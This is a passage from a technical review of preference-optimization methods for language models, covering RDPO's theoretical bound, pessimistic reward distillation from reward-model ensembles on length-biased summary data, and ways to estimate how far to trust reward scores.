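Neither error can be observed, because both are defined relative to the true reward. The theorem replaces $E_c$ with an upper bound that contains an unspecified constant and the factor $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is 55 for $R=1$ and about 485 million for $R=5$, so the bound cannot be used to choose $\beta_1$. The paper concludes that for ratings of any quality, some $\beta_1$ makes RDPO at least as good as DPO. This already follows from the RDPO loss, which approaches the DPO loss as $\beta_1$ grows.

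The theorem also assumes that the language model can represent the optimal policy, and the loss in performance grows if the trained model favours answers that are rare in the data. The theorem did not predict how the best setting varies with model size. A 1.7-billion-parameter model did best at $\beta_1=0.005$, or twenty times as much trust as for Zephyr. But the formula would, if anything, imply less trust for a smaller model, because the limit on $E_c$ shrinks when there are fewer possible policies.

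### Distilling from a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues take another approach to unreliable scores. Their basic method, reward distillation, is the same regression as cardinal DPO. To allow for error, they replace the single reward model with a set $S$ of plausible ones and look for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them:

$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in S}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}.$$

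Subtracting the reference model's average reward makes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined irrelevant. In practice they minimise

$$\min_{r\in S}\mathbb{E}\big[(m-\Delta_r)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $\Delta_r$ is the gap according to reward model $r$. For each batch, the loss uses the reward model that the current margins match best. The second term is the same penalty that offline VPO applies when it takes the reference model for calibration.

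Each reward model in $S$ implies an optimal policy. A theorem links the two formulas by showing that the pessimistic choice is the optimal policy closest to the reference model. If two reward models give gaps of 0.2 and 2.94, the pessimistic choice is the policy for 0.2.

For a finite set, however, the result fails when the reward models rank the answers differently. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and the reward gaps between them are 1 and −0.2. Any change to the policy then lowers the reward under one of the reward models, so the pessimistic choice is to keep the reference model. The theorem instead gives the policy for the gap of −0.2. The result holds if $S$ also contains every weighted average of its members, since one of those averages has a gap of zero.

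In their main experiment, which tested a skewed dataset, Fisch and colleagues relabelled Reddit summary pairs with a reward model that they treated as the true standard. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The mix of pairs was misleading, although every label was correct by that standard. They tuned each method separately on PaLM 2-XS.

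When the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, every method that used distillation beat DPO and IPO. The best was usually pessimistic distillation from five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, plain distillation from one reward model did best. Because that model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, this result is good evidence that smoothing alone can help. DPO with the penalty but without distillation did no better than the distillation methods.

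The five-model version worked because its members had different biases. On data that favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the reward models trained on pairs that favoured long ones. But Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem and deliberately built in this variety. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results.

On ordinary helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the differences were small. The five-model version beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO. Compared directly with DPO, the five-model version won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%.

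### How much to trust the scores

The most direct way to check a reward model is to test it against held-out human comparisons. Suppose the model scores the two responses in each of a group of pairs 2.94 apart on the Bradley-Terry scale. If these gaps are exact, people should agree with the model 95% of the time. If the true gaps vary around 2.94 with a variance of 1, agreement should be about 92%, and with a variance of 4, about 86%. About 500 comparisons are enough to tell 95% from 92%, and the measured agreement suggests a value for $V$ in ML-RDPO.

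Lower agreement could also mean that the scores are on too wide a scale. Several verdicts on each pair can separate the two explanations, because errors in the scores make win rates differ between pairs with the same score gap, while a wrong scale shifts those win rates equally. The check should use answers from the model in training and be repeated in each round of iterative training, since the answers change.

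Ensembles of reward models require less human effort, and the spread of their scores gives a separate variance for every pair. However, the spread reflects only errors that differ between members. If every member gives higher scores to longer answers, their scores for a long, mediocre answer will be similar, and the estimated variance will be too small.

MaPPO has no setting for how much to trust the reward estimate. A simple one would replace the coefficient $\Delta$ with $1-t(1-\Delta)$, where $t=0$ gives DPO and $t=1$ gives MaPPO. At $t=0.5$, the printer pair's coefficient would be 0.52 instead of 0.04. Finding the best $t$ would require trial runs judged by people or by a model other than the one that supplied the scores.
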